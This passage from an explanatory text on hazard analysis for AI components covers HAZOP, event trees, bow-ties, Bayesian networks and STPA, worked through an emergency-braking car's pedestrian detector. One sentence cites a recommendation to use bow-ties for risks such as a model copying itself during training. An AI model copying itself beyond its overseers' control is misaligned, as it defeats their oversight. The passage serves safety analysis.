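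Qi and colleagues assume that problems are easier to fix at the higher levels, and they let a team stop before the inner level if it has already found and dealt with all the hazards. A team can never be sure it has found them all, but for the braking car it would probably do better to spend its time on the labels and test images than on the layers.

### Applying guide words to the scene

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, used guide words to search for conditions that make computer vision fail. They followed the light from its source through the air, off the objects in the scene and into the camera, then the data into the algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations with 52 attributes in all, and used 17 guide words, including spatial ones such as "close" and "behind".

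Applying the guide word "no" to an object's texture, for example, gives a uniform surface with no details for an algorithm to match. Applying "spatial periodic" to the positions of objects gives a regular row of similar things, which an algorithm may confuse with one another. The same approach could help an FMEA team list causes of a missed pedestrian. "Less" applied to the reflectance of clothing gives a dark coat, and "less" applied to light intensity gives dusk, but the team would still have to think of combining the two.

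Zendel and colleagues checked whether the conditions on their list cause errors in stereo vision, in which an algorithm works out distances by matching the pictures from two cameras. Experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and looked for them in three public image collections. The collection with the most contained 76. The experts then outlined the affected areas, and the researchers ran six algorithms on the images. In every case, the error rate in the outlined areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate in the images as a whole. Patches of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole images, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference.

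This is better evidence than most adaptations of HAZOP have, but it comes from pixel-matching algorithms, and a learned pedestrian detector may have different weaknesses. For example, a detector that relies on zebra crossings would go wrong in a well-lit scene with none of the listed visual difficulties.

### How the list grows

If a team gives each of the eleven HILLS nodes three attributes and uses seven guide words, it has 11 × 3 × 7 = 231 deviations to discuss. At five minutes each, that is about 19 hours of meetings. Adding the five new guide words would raise the number of deviations to 396.

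Considering each deviation in several situations multiplies the number of cases again. When Molloy and McDermid analysed a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, they considered each deviation on a motorway, on a main road and in a town, because the same mistake takes the car onto a hard shoulder in one place and a pavement in another. Doing this for all 231 deviations would give 693 cases. They advise choosing a suitable level of detail and noting when a guide word only repeats an earlier result.

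The effort a HAZOP takes varies widely. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report 884 combinations of attribute and guide word, some with more than one meaning, and work that occupied nine experts over a year. Guiochet's group had one analyst per robot work from diagrams that engineers had already agreed on, and experts reviewed the results. For a mobile factory robot, the analyst considered 2,520 deviations, found 152 worth interpreting and identified 28 hazards in less than half a person-month. An analyst can evidently dismiss most combinations quickly if the diagrams make clear what should happen, but nobody can draw such a diagram for the inside of a pedestrian detector.

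### Deviation from what?

HAZOP depends on somebody having stated an intention. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses HAZOP as a step towards a fault tree and a model's error rate, and describes its underlying theory as being that risk comes from deviations from design or operating intentions. But developers do not explicitly specify what a learned component does, as Molloy and McDermid acknowledge. If the training data are the only statement of intent, applying guide words will not reveal that the annotators left out people at bus stops.

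Molloy and McDermid solve this by comparing the component's outputs with the real world. They look for what they call a hazardous internal system state, in which the system's picture of its surroundings, or of itself, differs significantly from the truth. The intention for the detector then becomes "mark every person", whatever the annotators marked, and failing to mark the people at the bus stop counts as a deviation. Salay and colleagues also work from outputs, building their safety argument on "hazardous misperception patterns", which let engineers analyse the car's motion separately from its perception.

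This reply is largely convincing. The five deviations for the braking car did not require anyone to define a pedestrian in pixels. But any system's estimate of its surroundings is slightly late and slightly inexact, so the team must decide what "significantly" means by setting limits in centimetres and milliseconds. It must also decide whether the detector should mark a person sitting in a parked car or a rider on a scooter. A HAZOP meeting is a good place to identify which of these decisions have not been made.

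Stating the intention at the outputs doesn't help if the intention is unsafe. Molloy and McDermid accept that methods centred on failure do not examine whether the intended function is safe. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, suggest measuring deviations from what the user expects instead, so a team asks what would happen if a robot did something earlier, or with less autonomy, than its user expected.

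Menon and Rainer tried this with five participants and an assistive robot called Ari. Using the guide word "more", participants identified loss of privacy, addiction to the robot and erosion of the user's confidence, among other hazards. Using "opposite", they identified deception and loss of trust. They thought they would have missed some of these hazards without the method. The trial was small and had no comparison group, and participants ran out of time before using every guide word. The hazards were also ethical ones rather than collisions.

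Even so, the change of baseline could be useful for the braking car. Suppose its makers designed it to brake for pedestrians but not for cyclists, and a driver expects it to brake for both. The driver may then wait for the car to brake for a cyclist. Applying "never" to "braking for cyclists" identifies this hazard even though the car has not deviated from its design.

### New guide words in 2025 and 2026

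*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a presentation from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, keeps the standard HAZOP procedure but changes the guide words for a self-driving factory vehicle that carries materials between machines. The new guide words include "misinterpretation", "bias amplification", "overconfidence" and "drift". In the sample worksheet, the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space, detects dark objects poorly, attempts a risky manoeuvre because its confidence in its clearance is too high, and moves more erratically as conditions change.

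"Overconfidence" is only the standard guide word "more" applied to confidence. "Bias amplification" names a known machine learning problem, so it works as a checklist item but is unlikely to lead a team to anything new. "Drift" is a real addition, because no standard guide word covers a slow decline over months.

Chambers found that most of the AI-related hazards came from the data pipeline and the algorithms. This is not very informative, since the study excluded hardware faults. More usefully, Chambers found that a one-off assessment goes out of date because changes in the data and the surroundings keep altering the risk.

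*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) stays closer to tradition and uses SHARD, a software variant of HAZOP. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a less traditional use of guide words, as a test of the people who decide whether an advanced AI system is safe. They would have 90 minutes, without automated help, to go through "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if" and find objections to the safety case that nobody has yet recorded. The exercise is a proposal and has no results yet, but it would show whether the decision-makers can find gaps for themselves.

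"Assumed" would be a good word to try on the safeguards column of an ordinary HAZOP worksheet. For example, Chambers lists a remote human override and emergency stop buttons as safeguards for the reflective floor, but the worksheet does not record how likely either is to work, or whether there would be time to use the buttons if the override failed.

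## What does an event tree show once an AI component has erred?

Event tree analysis quantifies the safeguards that a HAZOP worksheet only lists. The analyst assumes that something has already gone wrong, goes through the barriers in the order they would act, and calculates how often they all fail.

### Building the tree

For the emergency-braking car, the steps are:

1. Choose an initiating event. Here, the detector fails to mark a pedestrian in time for the car to stop.
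2. List the barriers in order of time. The radar can trigger braking, and if it doesn't, the driver can brake.
3. Draw two branches at each barrier, one for success and one for failure. Once the car has stopped, the later barriers no longer matter, so that path ends.
4. Give each branch a probability. The two branches at a barrier must add up to 1.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each path.

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. The radar fails to trigger braking in 10 per cent of those cases, and the driver fails to brake in time in 20 per cent of the cases where the radar has also failed. These figures are invented, and the detector is far better than the one in the taxi example.

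| Path | Calculation | Probability | Per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector marks the person | 1 − 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 999,900 |
| The detector misses, the radar triggers braking | 0.0001 × 0.9 | 0.00009 | 90 |
| The detector misses, the radar fails, the driver brakes | 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.000008 | 8 |
| The detector misses, the radar fails, the driver fails | 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.000002 | 2 |

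Only the last path ends in a collision, so the car hits 2 people per million encounters. Without a driver, it would hit 10. Halving any one of the three failure rates would halve the collisions, so the manufacturer may do better to improve the radar than to try to eliminate the detector's last few misses. Needless braking has a different initiating event and different barriers, so it needs its own tree.

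### Each probability depends on the path

The 10 per cent is the radar's failure rate among encounters in which the detector has already missed someone. An engineer who tests the radar by itself measures its failure rate across all encounters. Suppose that rate is only 2 per cent, and drivers in ordinary traffic fail to brake in time in 5 per cent of encounters. Multiplying these rates by the detector's gives 0.1 collisions per million encounters, a twentieth of the correct figure. Both rates could be accurate but wrong for this tree, because the detector's misses are concentrated among the hard cases. A child half hidden behind a parked van, for example, is hard for the detector, the radar and the driver to spot.

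*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on whether sensors fail independently. The framework supported the approval of a BMW that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In one worked example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the car should fail to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the whole system to support that estimate would take about 100,000 faultless stops, so assuming independence cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

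However, the three counts do not show whether the sensors missed the same people. If the second sensor's one miss was also one of the third sensor's two, the car failed to brake once in 1,000 encounters. Applying the same estimating rule to the whole system would then give a failure rate of about 1 in 500, roughly 180 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Werling and colleagues present that calculation only as a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependence. But Touzet and colleagues observe that published estimates of the risks of advanced AI tend to overlook dependencies between events.

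Nuclear engineers have long used records of past breakdowns to correct for dependent failures. In *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026) cite an industry figure that about 1.4 per cent of failure events in pairs of emergency diesel generators disable both. The database they used held only 52 generator failures, and they note that new reactor designs may have no operating history. A newly retrained detector also has little or no operating history.

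The driver's 20 per cent also depends on how much time is left. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, asked 16 experienced navigators and 16 gamers to take over a simulated autonomous ferry and avoid collisions. The time available affected their takeovers most, followed by task complexity and whether they had a warning beforehand. Experience made no significant difference. A simulated ferry differs greatly from a car, but the result is a good reason not to apply a failure rate from drivers who had three seconds' notice to a path that leaves them one second.

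### Errors that are not simply yes or no

The detector can also mark a person late. If a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and the detector first marks the person at 15 metres, the vehicle hits them at just under 30 km/h. If it first marks them at 10 metres, the collision speed is about 43 km/h. In a tree with only "marked" and "missed" branches, neither branch fits these cases well.

One remedy is to draw more branches, provided that no encounter fits two of them. The analyst could use "beyond 19 metres" (far enough to stop), "10 to 19 metres" and "under 10 metres or never", and give each its own outcome. Cheng and colleagues similarly allow an event to turn out adequate, inadequate or failed. But the tree grows quickly, since three events give up to 8 paths with two outcomes each and up to 27 with three.

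Adding branches to an event tree does not remove the arbitrary boundaries between them. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. An error of 0.99 metres would go on the success branch and one of 1.01 metres on the failure branch, although the danger is practically the same. They treat such errors separately from outright failures and estimate the remaining risk by simulating many versions of each hazardous scenario. Simulation seems better suited to these errors, though an event tree can still summarise the results.

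An event tree can understate the risk from repeated errors if it treats them as independent. The detector examines many images during one encounter, and a miss in a single image is usually harmless. Suppose it misses a person in 10 per cent of images, and the car fails to brake only after five misses in a row. The chance of that could be close to 1 in 10, because successive images look almost the same, and a dark coat that hides someone in the first will probably hide them in the next four. Treating the misses as independent would put the chance at 1 in 100,000. The analyst can avoid this mistake by counting misses per encounter, as the worked tree does, but then somebody has to measure that rate directly.

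Another option is a model in which the car moves between states and can err in each. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives a simulated car a chance of overlooking a hazard whenever it enters one of four hazardous states. Some experiments allow the error in only one state and others in all four. As expected, lowering the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 visibly reduced both serious and minor accidents, and the model also gives the size of the reduction.

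Bui and colleagues put a small event tree inside a simulation. The tree branches on whether maintenance staff notice damage to a generator coupling, decide to act on it and repair it properly. The simulation covers forty years in twelve-hour steps, and a poor repair can leave the coupling misaligned, which makes later cracking worse. An ordinary event tree is drawn once and cannot carry such damage forward. For the same reason, it would not show a driver gradually becoming less attentive.

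### Adding the causes: the bow-tie

The worked tree starts with a missed pedestrian and would look the same whether the detector missed them because of dusk, a dirty lens or a gap in the training images. To include the causes, analysts put a fault tree to the left of the event tree so that both meet at the same event, forming a bow-tie shape. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) describes the left side as the assessment of prevention and the right as the assessment of consequences. The diagram contains only logic, so analysts have to add any probabilities.

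For the car, the central event is "the detector has not marked the person in time". The fault tree on the left might give three ways for this to happen, joined by OR:

- Dirt covers the camera lens.
- Other programs slow the processor.
- The person wears a dark coat at dusk AND the training images included too few such people.

The last line combines a random event (someone in a dark coat arrives) with a systematic one (the gap in the training images). A fault tree only arranges causes that somebody has thought of, so FMEA worksheets and HAZOP guide words can help the team find entries like this.

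The left side also doesn't model the inside of the network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes a learned sign detector in a fault tree for an emergency braking system. The detector's malfunction is a basic event, so the tree doesn't break it down into causes. The paper classes the malfunction as insufficient performance rather than a random hardware failure, and separates false confirmations of a sign from failures to confirm a real one. An analyst can use this to assign the detector a share of the permitted failure rate, but not to find out which signs it will miss.

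If the analyst carries only a probability from the left side to the right, the analysis loses the cause of the error, which may also affect the barriers on the right. For example, dusk impairs the driver's view as well as the camera's, but a dirty lens impairs only the camera's. A single figure of 20 per cent for the driver averages over both cases. The analyst can instead draw a separate event tree for each important cause, or use a Bayesian network, which keeps the shared cause in the calculation.

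*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends bow-ties to developers of advanced AI for events such as a model copying itself during training or users bypassing access limits. It cites their simplicity and focus on controls as strengths, but notes that they tend to oversimplify and often make existing knowledge explicit instead of producing new knowledge. This description also seems to fit the bow-tie for the car.

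### Cars, ships and reactors

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, built a bow-tie for a simulated car quite like the example. A neural network steers and sets the speed from camera images, and a separate radar system can order emergency braking. The central event is that the car approaches an obstruction at an unsafe speed, either because a pedestrian crosses or because another vehicle is in the way. The collision rate is then:

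(pedestrian rate × chance that the network fails to slow down + vehicle rate × chance that the network fails to slow down) × chance that emergency braking fails

Software recalculates this during the drive. Monitors check for blurred or blocked cameras and for images unlike those in training, and the software adjusts the network's chance of coping based on the results. Rain lowers the radar's chance of success, and a breakdown reduces it to zero. The researchers ran 300 simulations in which slow or stopped vehicles were the only threat, to see how well the network handled them.

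They then compared the estimates with 608 simulated drives, which averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. The estimates matched the collisions better than a fixed rate did, even though they had calculated the fixed rate afterwards from the same drives. Estimates above one collision a minute were too high. Predictions are easy to check for a car that crashes nearly once a minute, but Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that accidents in finished products often need rare combinations of conditions, which random sampling seldom produces. They also assume that the barriers fail independently once the conditions are known. This assumption is safer than assuming independence regardless of the weather, but it leaves out any shared cause that no monitor measures.

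Event trees can also compare an automated system with the one it replaces. Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, did this for B ZERO, a German project to let a cargo ship navigate for up to eight hours with nobody on the bridge. They drew matching event trees for an attended and an unattended bridge and used fault trees to supply the branch probabilities. When another ship is on a collision course, the unattended tree goes through the automatic lookout, the collision-avoidance software, the ship's controller, the handover to a human, the human's own manoeuvre and finally evasive action by the other ship. Some of the inputs were:

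| Event | Probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection fails | 0.000229 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Collision avoidance fails | 0.0258 | 1 in 39 |
| Handover to a human fails | 0.0479 | 1 in 21 |
| Human error | 0.0232 | 1 in 43 |

On these figures, perception is a small part of the problem, and the handover is the least reliable of the four steps. However, the software figures came from preliminary tests and expert opinion. Comparing the two trees partly cancels errors in the inputs they share, such as the other ship's behaviour, but not errors in the figures for the new software, which appear in only one tree.

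Work on nuclear plants has so far dealt less with AI. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) build fault trees for the software in digital reactor controls. They then trace the effects of software failures through accident scenarios for a generic reactor, including coolant leaks. They discuss AI-aided control only as a future application, and they stress that their analyses demonstrate the method and do not evaluate actual systems.

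When people and software hand control back and forth, analysts often use an event sequence diagram, a more flexible event tree drawn as a flowchart. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2020), in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety*, combined one with a breakdown of the tasks that the operator and the ship's software must each perform to avoid a collision. Analysts can then see which of the operator's tasks depend on the software doing something first.

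Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*, drew a similar diagram for a driverless taxi travelling without passengers. If something interrupts the trip, the first barrier is the car's own fallback, such as stopping safely. The second is a remote operator, who can send a command if there is time. The diagram has five end states, ranging from a completed trip to a risk of collision. It includes no probabilities and allows only one interruption per trip.

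A fault tree beneath the operator's branch lists reasons the operator might not step in, including that the car sends uninformative data because its perception system has failed unnoticed. The same fault could already have prevented the car from recognising that it needed to stop, in which case both barriers would fail together.

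## What does a Bayesian network add to an event tree?

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause as its own node. If one unnoticed fault disables a driverless taxi's fallback and misleads its remote operator, an event tree can reflect this only through the probabilities on its branches. In a network, the analyst draws the fault once, with an arrow to each barrier it weakens.

### Variables, arrows and tables

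Each variable in a network can take several values, such as "hidden" and "visible". An arrow from one variable, called the parent, to another means that the probability of each value of the second variable depends directly on the parent's value. The arrows cannot form a loop, so feedback has to be modelled another way.

Every variable also has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A variable without parents has one set of probabilities.

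To find the probability that all the variables take particular values, the analyst multiplies one entry from each table. Mohan, van Gelder and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-hazard probabilistic safety assessments using Bayesian networks*, write the rule in this form, where the upright bar means "given":

p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = p(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × p(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. If two barriers share a parent and no other path of arrows connects them, the analyst is assuming that they fail independently once the parent's value is known.

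### A pedestrian half hidden by a van

The event tree for the emergency-braking car gave 2 collisions per million encounters, using failure rates for the radar and the driver that applied only when the earlier barriers had failed. Suppose instead that engineers measured the same rates across all encounters, and that a parked van or something similar partly hides the pedestrian in 10 per cent of them. The tables, with invented values, are:

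| | Hidden (10%) | Visible (90%) | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the person | 0.00073 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |
| Radar fails to trigger braking | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Driver fails to brake in time | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

The network has an arrow from "hidden or visible" to each of the three barriers. The car hits the person only if all three fail:

- Hidden: 0.1 × 0.00073 × 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.0000261
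- Visible: 0.9 × 0.00003 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0000002

The total is about 26 collisions per million encounters. Multiplying the overall rates would still give 2, because they haven't changed.

The analyst can also use the tables to reason backwards, from an effect to its likely cause. Before anything goes wrong, the chance that the pedestrian is partly hidden is 10 per cent. That chance rises to 73 per cent if the detector misses the pedestrian, 97 per cent if the radar also fails, and about 99 per cent after a collision. On these figures, a manufacturer that wants fewer collisions should concentrate almost entirely on partly hidden pedestrians.

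An event tree gives the same total if its probabilities are correctly conditioned. The radar fails in 41.5 per cent of the encounters in which the detector has missed, and the driver fails in about 63 per cent of those in which both have failed. Multiplying these by the detector's miss rate of 0.0001 gives 26 per million. Unlike the tree, the network shows where the 41.5 and 63 per cent come from. If a city bans parking near crossings and halves the share of hidden pedestrians, the analyst changes that share in the network, and the total falls to about 13 per million. In the event tree, all three failure rates would be out of date, and nothing in the diagram would show that they were.

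### Cause or correlation?

A shared cause does not always make this much difference. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree with a network for a car that has two sensors, again using invented data. The fault tree treats its basic causes as independent. In the network, heavy traffic makes the first sensor's view more likely to be blocked and directly impairs the second sensor.

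The whole system is 9.6 times as likely to miss an object in heavy traffic as in light traffic. If the view is also largely blocked, a miss is 32 times as likely as in light traffic with a clear view. Yet the system's overall miss rate is only about 6 per cent higher than it would be if the sensors failed independently, because traffic has little effect on the first sensor. The parked van matters much more than traffic because it badly weakens all three barriers.

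For prediction alone, the arrows in a Bayesian network can point either way. An arrow from "detector misses" to "dark" can represent the same correlation as one from "dark" to "detector misses". Gansch and colleagues recommend always drawing them from cause to effect, because an engineer can then work out what would happen if somebody changed the system.

In one example, a camera-based detector misses 4.8 per cent of brightly lit objects and 5.5 per cent of all objects, so an engineer might decide to brighten every image. But the detector does better on brightly lit objects mainly because bright light usually comes with sunny weather. Within each kind of weather, it does best in medium light. Brightening the images raises the miss rate to 5.66 per cent, while shifting them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 per cent.

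The direction of the arrows also limits the network that Qi and colleagues sketched for HILLS, their three-level version of HAZOP. They wanted to connect problems in a model's development with problems inside the model. Their arrows run from a security threat to its causes, and from the causes to the mitigations. A threat can have causes at two levels, and a mitigation can address two causes.

The sketch shows which items belong together, but no arrow leads from a mitigation to the threat, so an analyst can't calculate how much the mitigation would reduce the threat. The probabilities are only illustrative. Qi and colleagues also found it hard to express the more abstract, higher-level ideas as variables, and they describe using such a network in practice in HILLS as an open challenge.

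### Filling the tables

The tables grow quickly as causes are added. If a missed pedestrian has ten possible yes-or-no causes, the table needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. No expert could sensibly estimate that many. Even 20,000 recorded encounters would average fewer than 20 per combination, and many rare combinations would have none.

A shortcut called noisy-OR needs only about ten numbers. The analyst gives each cause a probability of producing a miss and assumes that the causes act independently. The detector then succeeds only if none of the causes present produces a miss. If a dark coat causes a miss 1 per cent of the time and dusk 2 per cent, the probability of a miss with both present is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or just under 3 per cent. An eleventh number can cover unlisted causes.

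The noisy-OR shortcut is risky for a learned component. Suppose the training images include many dark coats by day and pale coats at dusk, but hardly any dark coats at dusk. The detector might then miss 30 per cent of people in dark coats at dusk, while noisy-OR would still give 3 per cent. An analyst who suspects this can add the combination to the network as a separate cause.

Where data are lacking, experts must supply the probabilities in the tables. Touzet and colleagues warn that people overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, so a recent and widely reported crash could distort an estimate. They recommend diverse panels, training in how to estimate probabilities, and formal procedures such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. Gansch and colleagues prefer to use experts to draw the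 arrows and data to fill the tables, because experts' probability estimates are prone to bias.

*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) studies a neural network that detects objects with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Two experts drew a diagram with seven variables. In the diagram, weather affects the road surface and the lighting, and these affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (something blocks the view of the object) and truncation (part of the object is cut off) all influence whether the detector misses an object.

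The researchers filled the tables by counting about 20,000 recorded instances, most of them from motorways near Stuttgart. They made separate tables for each 20-by-10-metre patch of ground around the car. As expected, the detector missed largely hidden objects more often than fully visible ones. Reasoning backwards from a miss, they found that heavy occlusion had more influence than daylight.

The network predicted misses with roughly 75 per cent accuracy. Adee and colleagues caution that such a figure may be too high if the test recordings come from the same places as the training recordings. They also point out that rare conditions, such as tunnel lighting, provide too few cases for a reliable estimate.

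Counting can also produce a misleading zero. Some patches had no misses of fully visible objects although neighbouring patches had many, and the researchers wanted more data before trusting those results. Werling and colleagues avoid zeros in their sensor estimates by using a rule that, in effect, adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary success. If there are no misses, the estimated miss rate is then 1 in 10 after 8 encounters and 1 in 1,002 after 1,000.

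### Finding causes that the experts left out

Accurate tables don't help if an important cause is missing from the diagram. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, looked for missing causes in the same lidar network:

1. They used the tables to flag scenes with an unusually large share of improbable outcomes. On average, this selected about 3.7 per cent of the test scenes.
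2. Experts examined the flagged scenes and suggested causes that the diagram lacked.
3. The researchers added a suggested cause, refilled the tables and counted the flagged scenes again. A large drop was evidence that the cause belonged in the diagram.

The experts examined 62 scenes the researchers had flagged for surprising misses, and saw a possible new cause in 33 of them. They named heavy traffic and vehicle size most often, and in five scenes they pointed to cars on a trailer. Adding traffic density to the network reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25 per cent for misses and 50 per cent for occlusion. The researchers therefore drew arrows from traffic density to misses and occlusion, making it a common cause of both.

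Other suggestions did less well. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving increased the number of flagged scenes by 29 per cent, so the experts rejected it. The difference between motorway and city driving remained unclear because less than 0.5 per cent of the data came from cities. Removing truncation, one of the experts' original causes, had almost no effect.

This is a practical way to improve a diagram, since nobody could study thousands of scenes by eye. It still needs an expert to recognise the cause and labels to test it. The recordings had no labels for cars on trailers, so the researchers could not test that possible cause. Adee and colleagues accept that a network may remain incomplete after many rounds.

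### A ship and a nuclear plant

Engineers can also run a network while a vehicle is moving. In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) built one into the route-planning software of a simulated autonomous ship entering the harbour at Kristiansund in Norway. For points along each possible route, the software enters the water depth, the distance to the shore and the predicted positions of other vessels into the network, which calculates how likely a collision or grounding is and how severe it would be. The planner rejects any stretch of a route where the combined risk score exceeds a limit at even one of these points.

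One calculation takes about 0.19 milliseconds, so nearly 88,000 fit into the 16.7 seconds before the ship needs a new plan. Gezer and colleagues kept the tables manageable by using "ranked nodes", which generate a whole table from one weight per parent and a measure of uncertainty. They chose these values themselves and did not calibrate the network against accident data, so they say that the results are for comparing positions and are not accident frequencies. The planner treats collision and grounding as independent when it combines their scores, although they share causes in the network, so it discards some of the dependence that the network contains.

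The nuclear study by Mohan and colleagues shows how large a network can become and how much can depend on a human barrier, although it involves no AI. The researchers modelled floods and earthquakes at an imaginary plant on a real German site. In the accident they studied, the plant loses its outside power, all four emergency diesel generators fail, and then a cooling system fails. They converted existing event trees and fault trees into networks, and one part alone had 742 variables and 1,155 arrows.

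The researchers estimated the probability of the accident at 1.32 in 10 million per year. The accident is more than four times as likely if the operator fails to start and control the emergency water supply as it is if the operator succeeds. Greater stress and less time to respond during a flood or earthquake could raise the accident probability by up to 77 per cent. However, the researchers assumed the values in the tables that link these hazards to stress and available time, so the 77 per cent figure shows how sensitive the model is to these factors and does not measure their effect on real operators.

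Running the whole network took 14 minutes. Splitting it into linked parts cut the time to 3 minutes but lost some of the dependence between them, because the parts pass on only overall probabilities. The accident estimate fell only slightly, to 1.31 in 10 million. The loss could be larger in another version of the model, so Mohan and colleagues recommend checking every split version against the whole network.

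### Does an expert-filled network give false precision?

A critic could object that a network turns guesses into a number that looks like a measurement. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not express the uncertainty in the judgements it is based on.

The objection is fair if the analyst reports only one figure. Suppose experts can say only that the radar fails for between 30 and 80 per cent of hidden pedestrians. With the other entries unchanged, the car hits between 14 and 38 people per million encounters. The analyst should report that range instead of "26.3". The range would be wider if the other entries were also uncertain.

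Every assumption in the network is open to inspection, so a colleague can dispute the 0.55 for the radar and see how a different value changes the result. Changing the entries one at a time also shows which ones deserve the most effort. Doubling the radar's failure rate for visible pedestrians, from 0.05 to 0.1, raises the total by less than 1 per cent, so the experts should spend their time on the rates for hidden pedestrians. Multiplying the three overall rates assumes that the barriers fail independently, but this assumption is much easier to overlook.

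The analyst can also update the entries with test data. Suppose the team gives the experts' 0.55 the same weight as 20 trials with 11 failures. Engineers then stage 200 encounters with partly hidden pedestrians, and the radar fails in 70. The combined estimate is 81 failures in 220 trials, or 37 per cent, and the expected number of collisions falls from 26 to about 18 per million. The weight of 20 trials is a judgement, but it matters less as real trials accumulate.

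This defence is weaker when the diagram itself is wrong. The braking network, for example, leaves out dusk, which is another shared cause. If the engineers stage all 200 encounters at noon, they will get a better estimate for the radar but won't find out that dusk is missing.

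## How does STPA find hazards when no component has failed?

A Bayesian network shows how a condition such as a parked van weakens several barriers at once. An STPA diagram instead shows who gives commands to whom and what information they have when they do so. The analyst first asks when each command would be dangerous, then why anyone or anything would give it. The reason could be a broken part, or a rule that suited last year's design but doesn't suit this year's.

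Leveson and Thomas give an example that doesn't involve AI. A rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The devices all worked as designed, but the movement of ferries triggered them when customers took the cars aboard, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks hauled the cars away.

### Hazards and the control structure

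The first step is to list losses (here, hitting a pedestrian or being hit from behind) and hazards. The emergency-braking car's two hazards are already familiar and need only labels:

- H1: the car closes on a person without braking in time.
- H2: the car brakes hard on a clear road.

Both hazards describe the whole car. "The detector misses a person" is a cause, so it doesn't belong on the list. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a component this early makes it easy to overlook causes elsewhere. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. For H1, the car must brake in time whenever it approaches a person.

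The second step is to draw the control structure. A controller is any person, team or program that gives commands. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs back up. For the car, the structure looks like this, with the most authority at the top:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's engineers | Release a new detector; set the lowest confidence that the braking software accepts | Test results; crash reports |
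| Driver | Brake; steer; switch automatic braking off | The view of the road; the dashboard; the feel of the car |
| Braking software | Brake | The detector's marks; radar tracks; the car's speed |

The pedestrian detector supplies feedback to the braking software. It gives no commands, so it is not a controller here. The diagram shows the commands and feedback in the design, without assuming that anyone obeys the commands or that the feedback is accurate. Drawing it can already expose a gap. In this car, for example, the engineers who set the minimum confidence for accepting a mark never learn which marks the software ignored.

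### When would "brake" be dangerous?

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe because a controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or holds it for the wrong length of time. This is the table for the braking software's command "brake":

| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
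|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not command braking when a person is in the car's path | H1 |
| Given | The software commands hard braking when the road ahead is clear | H2 |
| Given, but too weakly | The software commands gentle braking when only full braking would stop the car short of a person | H1 |
| Too late | The software commands braking at 50 km/h when a person in the path is already less than 19 metres away | H1 |
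| Stopped too soon | The software releases the brakes when a person drops out of the camera's view but is still in front of the car | H1 |
| Held too long | The software keeps braking hard after the person has left the road | H2 |

Each entry describes the actual situation on the road, regardless of what the software has detected. An entry such as "The software does not brake because it has no mark for the person" would mix the unsafe action with its cause, which the analyst identifies in the next step. The analyst also ignores existing safeguards at this step. An attentive driver might prevent the collision in the first row, but the manufacturer still wants software that brakes. Each row can therefore be inverted into a requirement, such as "the software must command braking whenever a person is in the path".

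Leveson and Thomas call the four ways a command can go wrong provably complete. Even if they are, the table may still be incomplete, because the analyst had to think of a person dropping out of the camera's view, a situation that can't be derived from the four categories.

### An accident in which every part works

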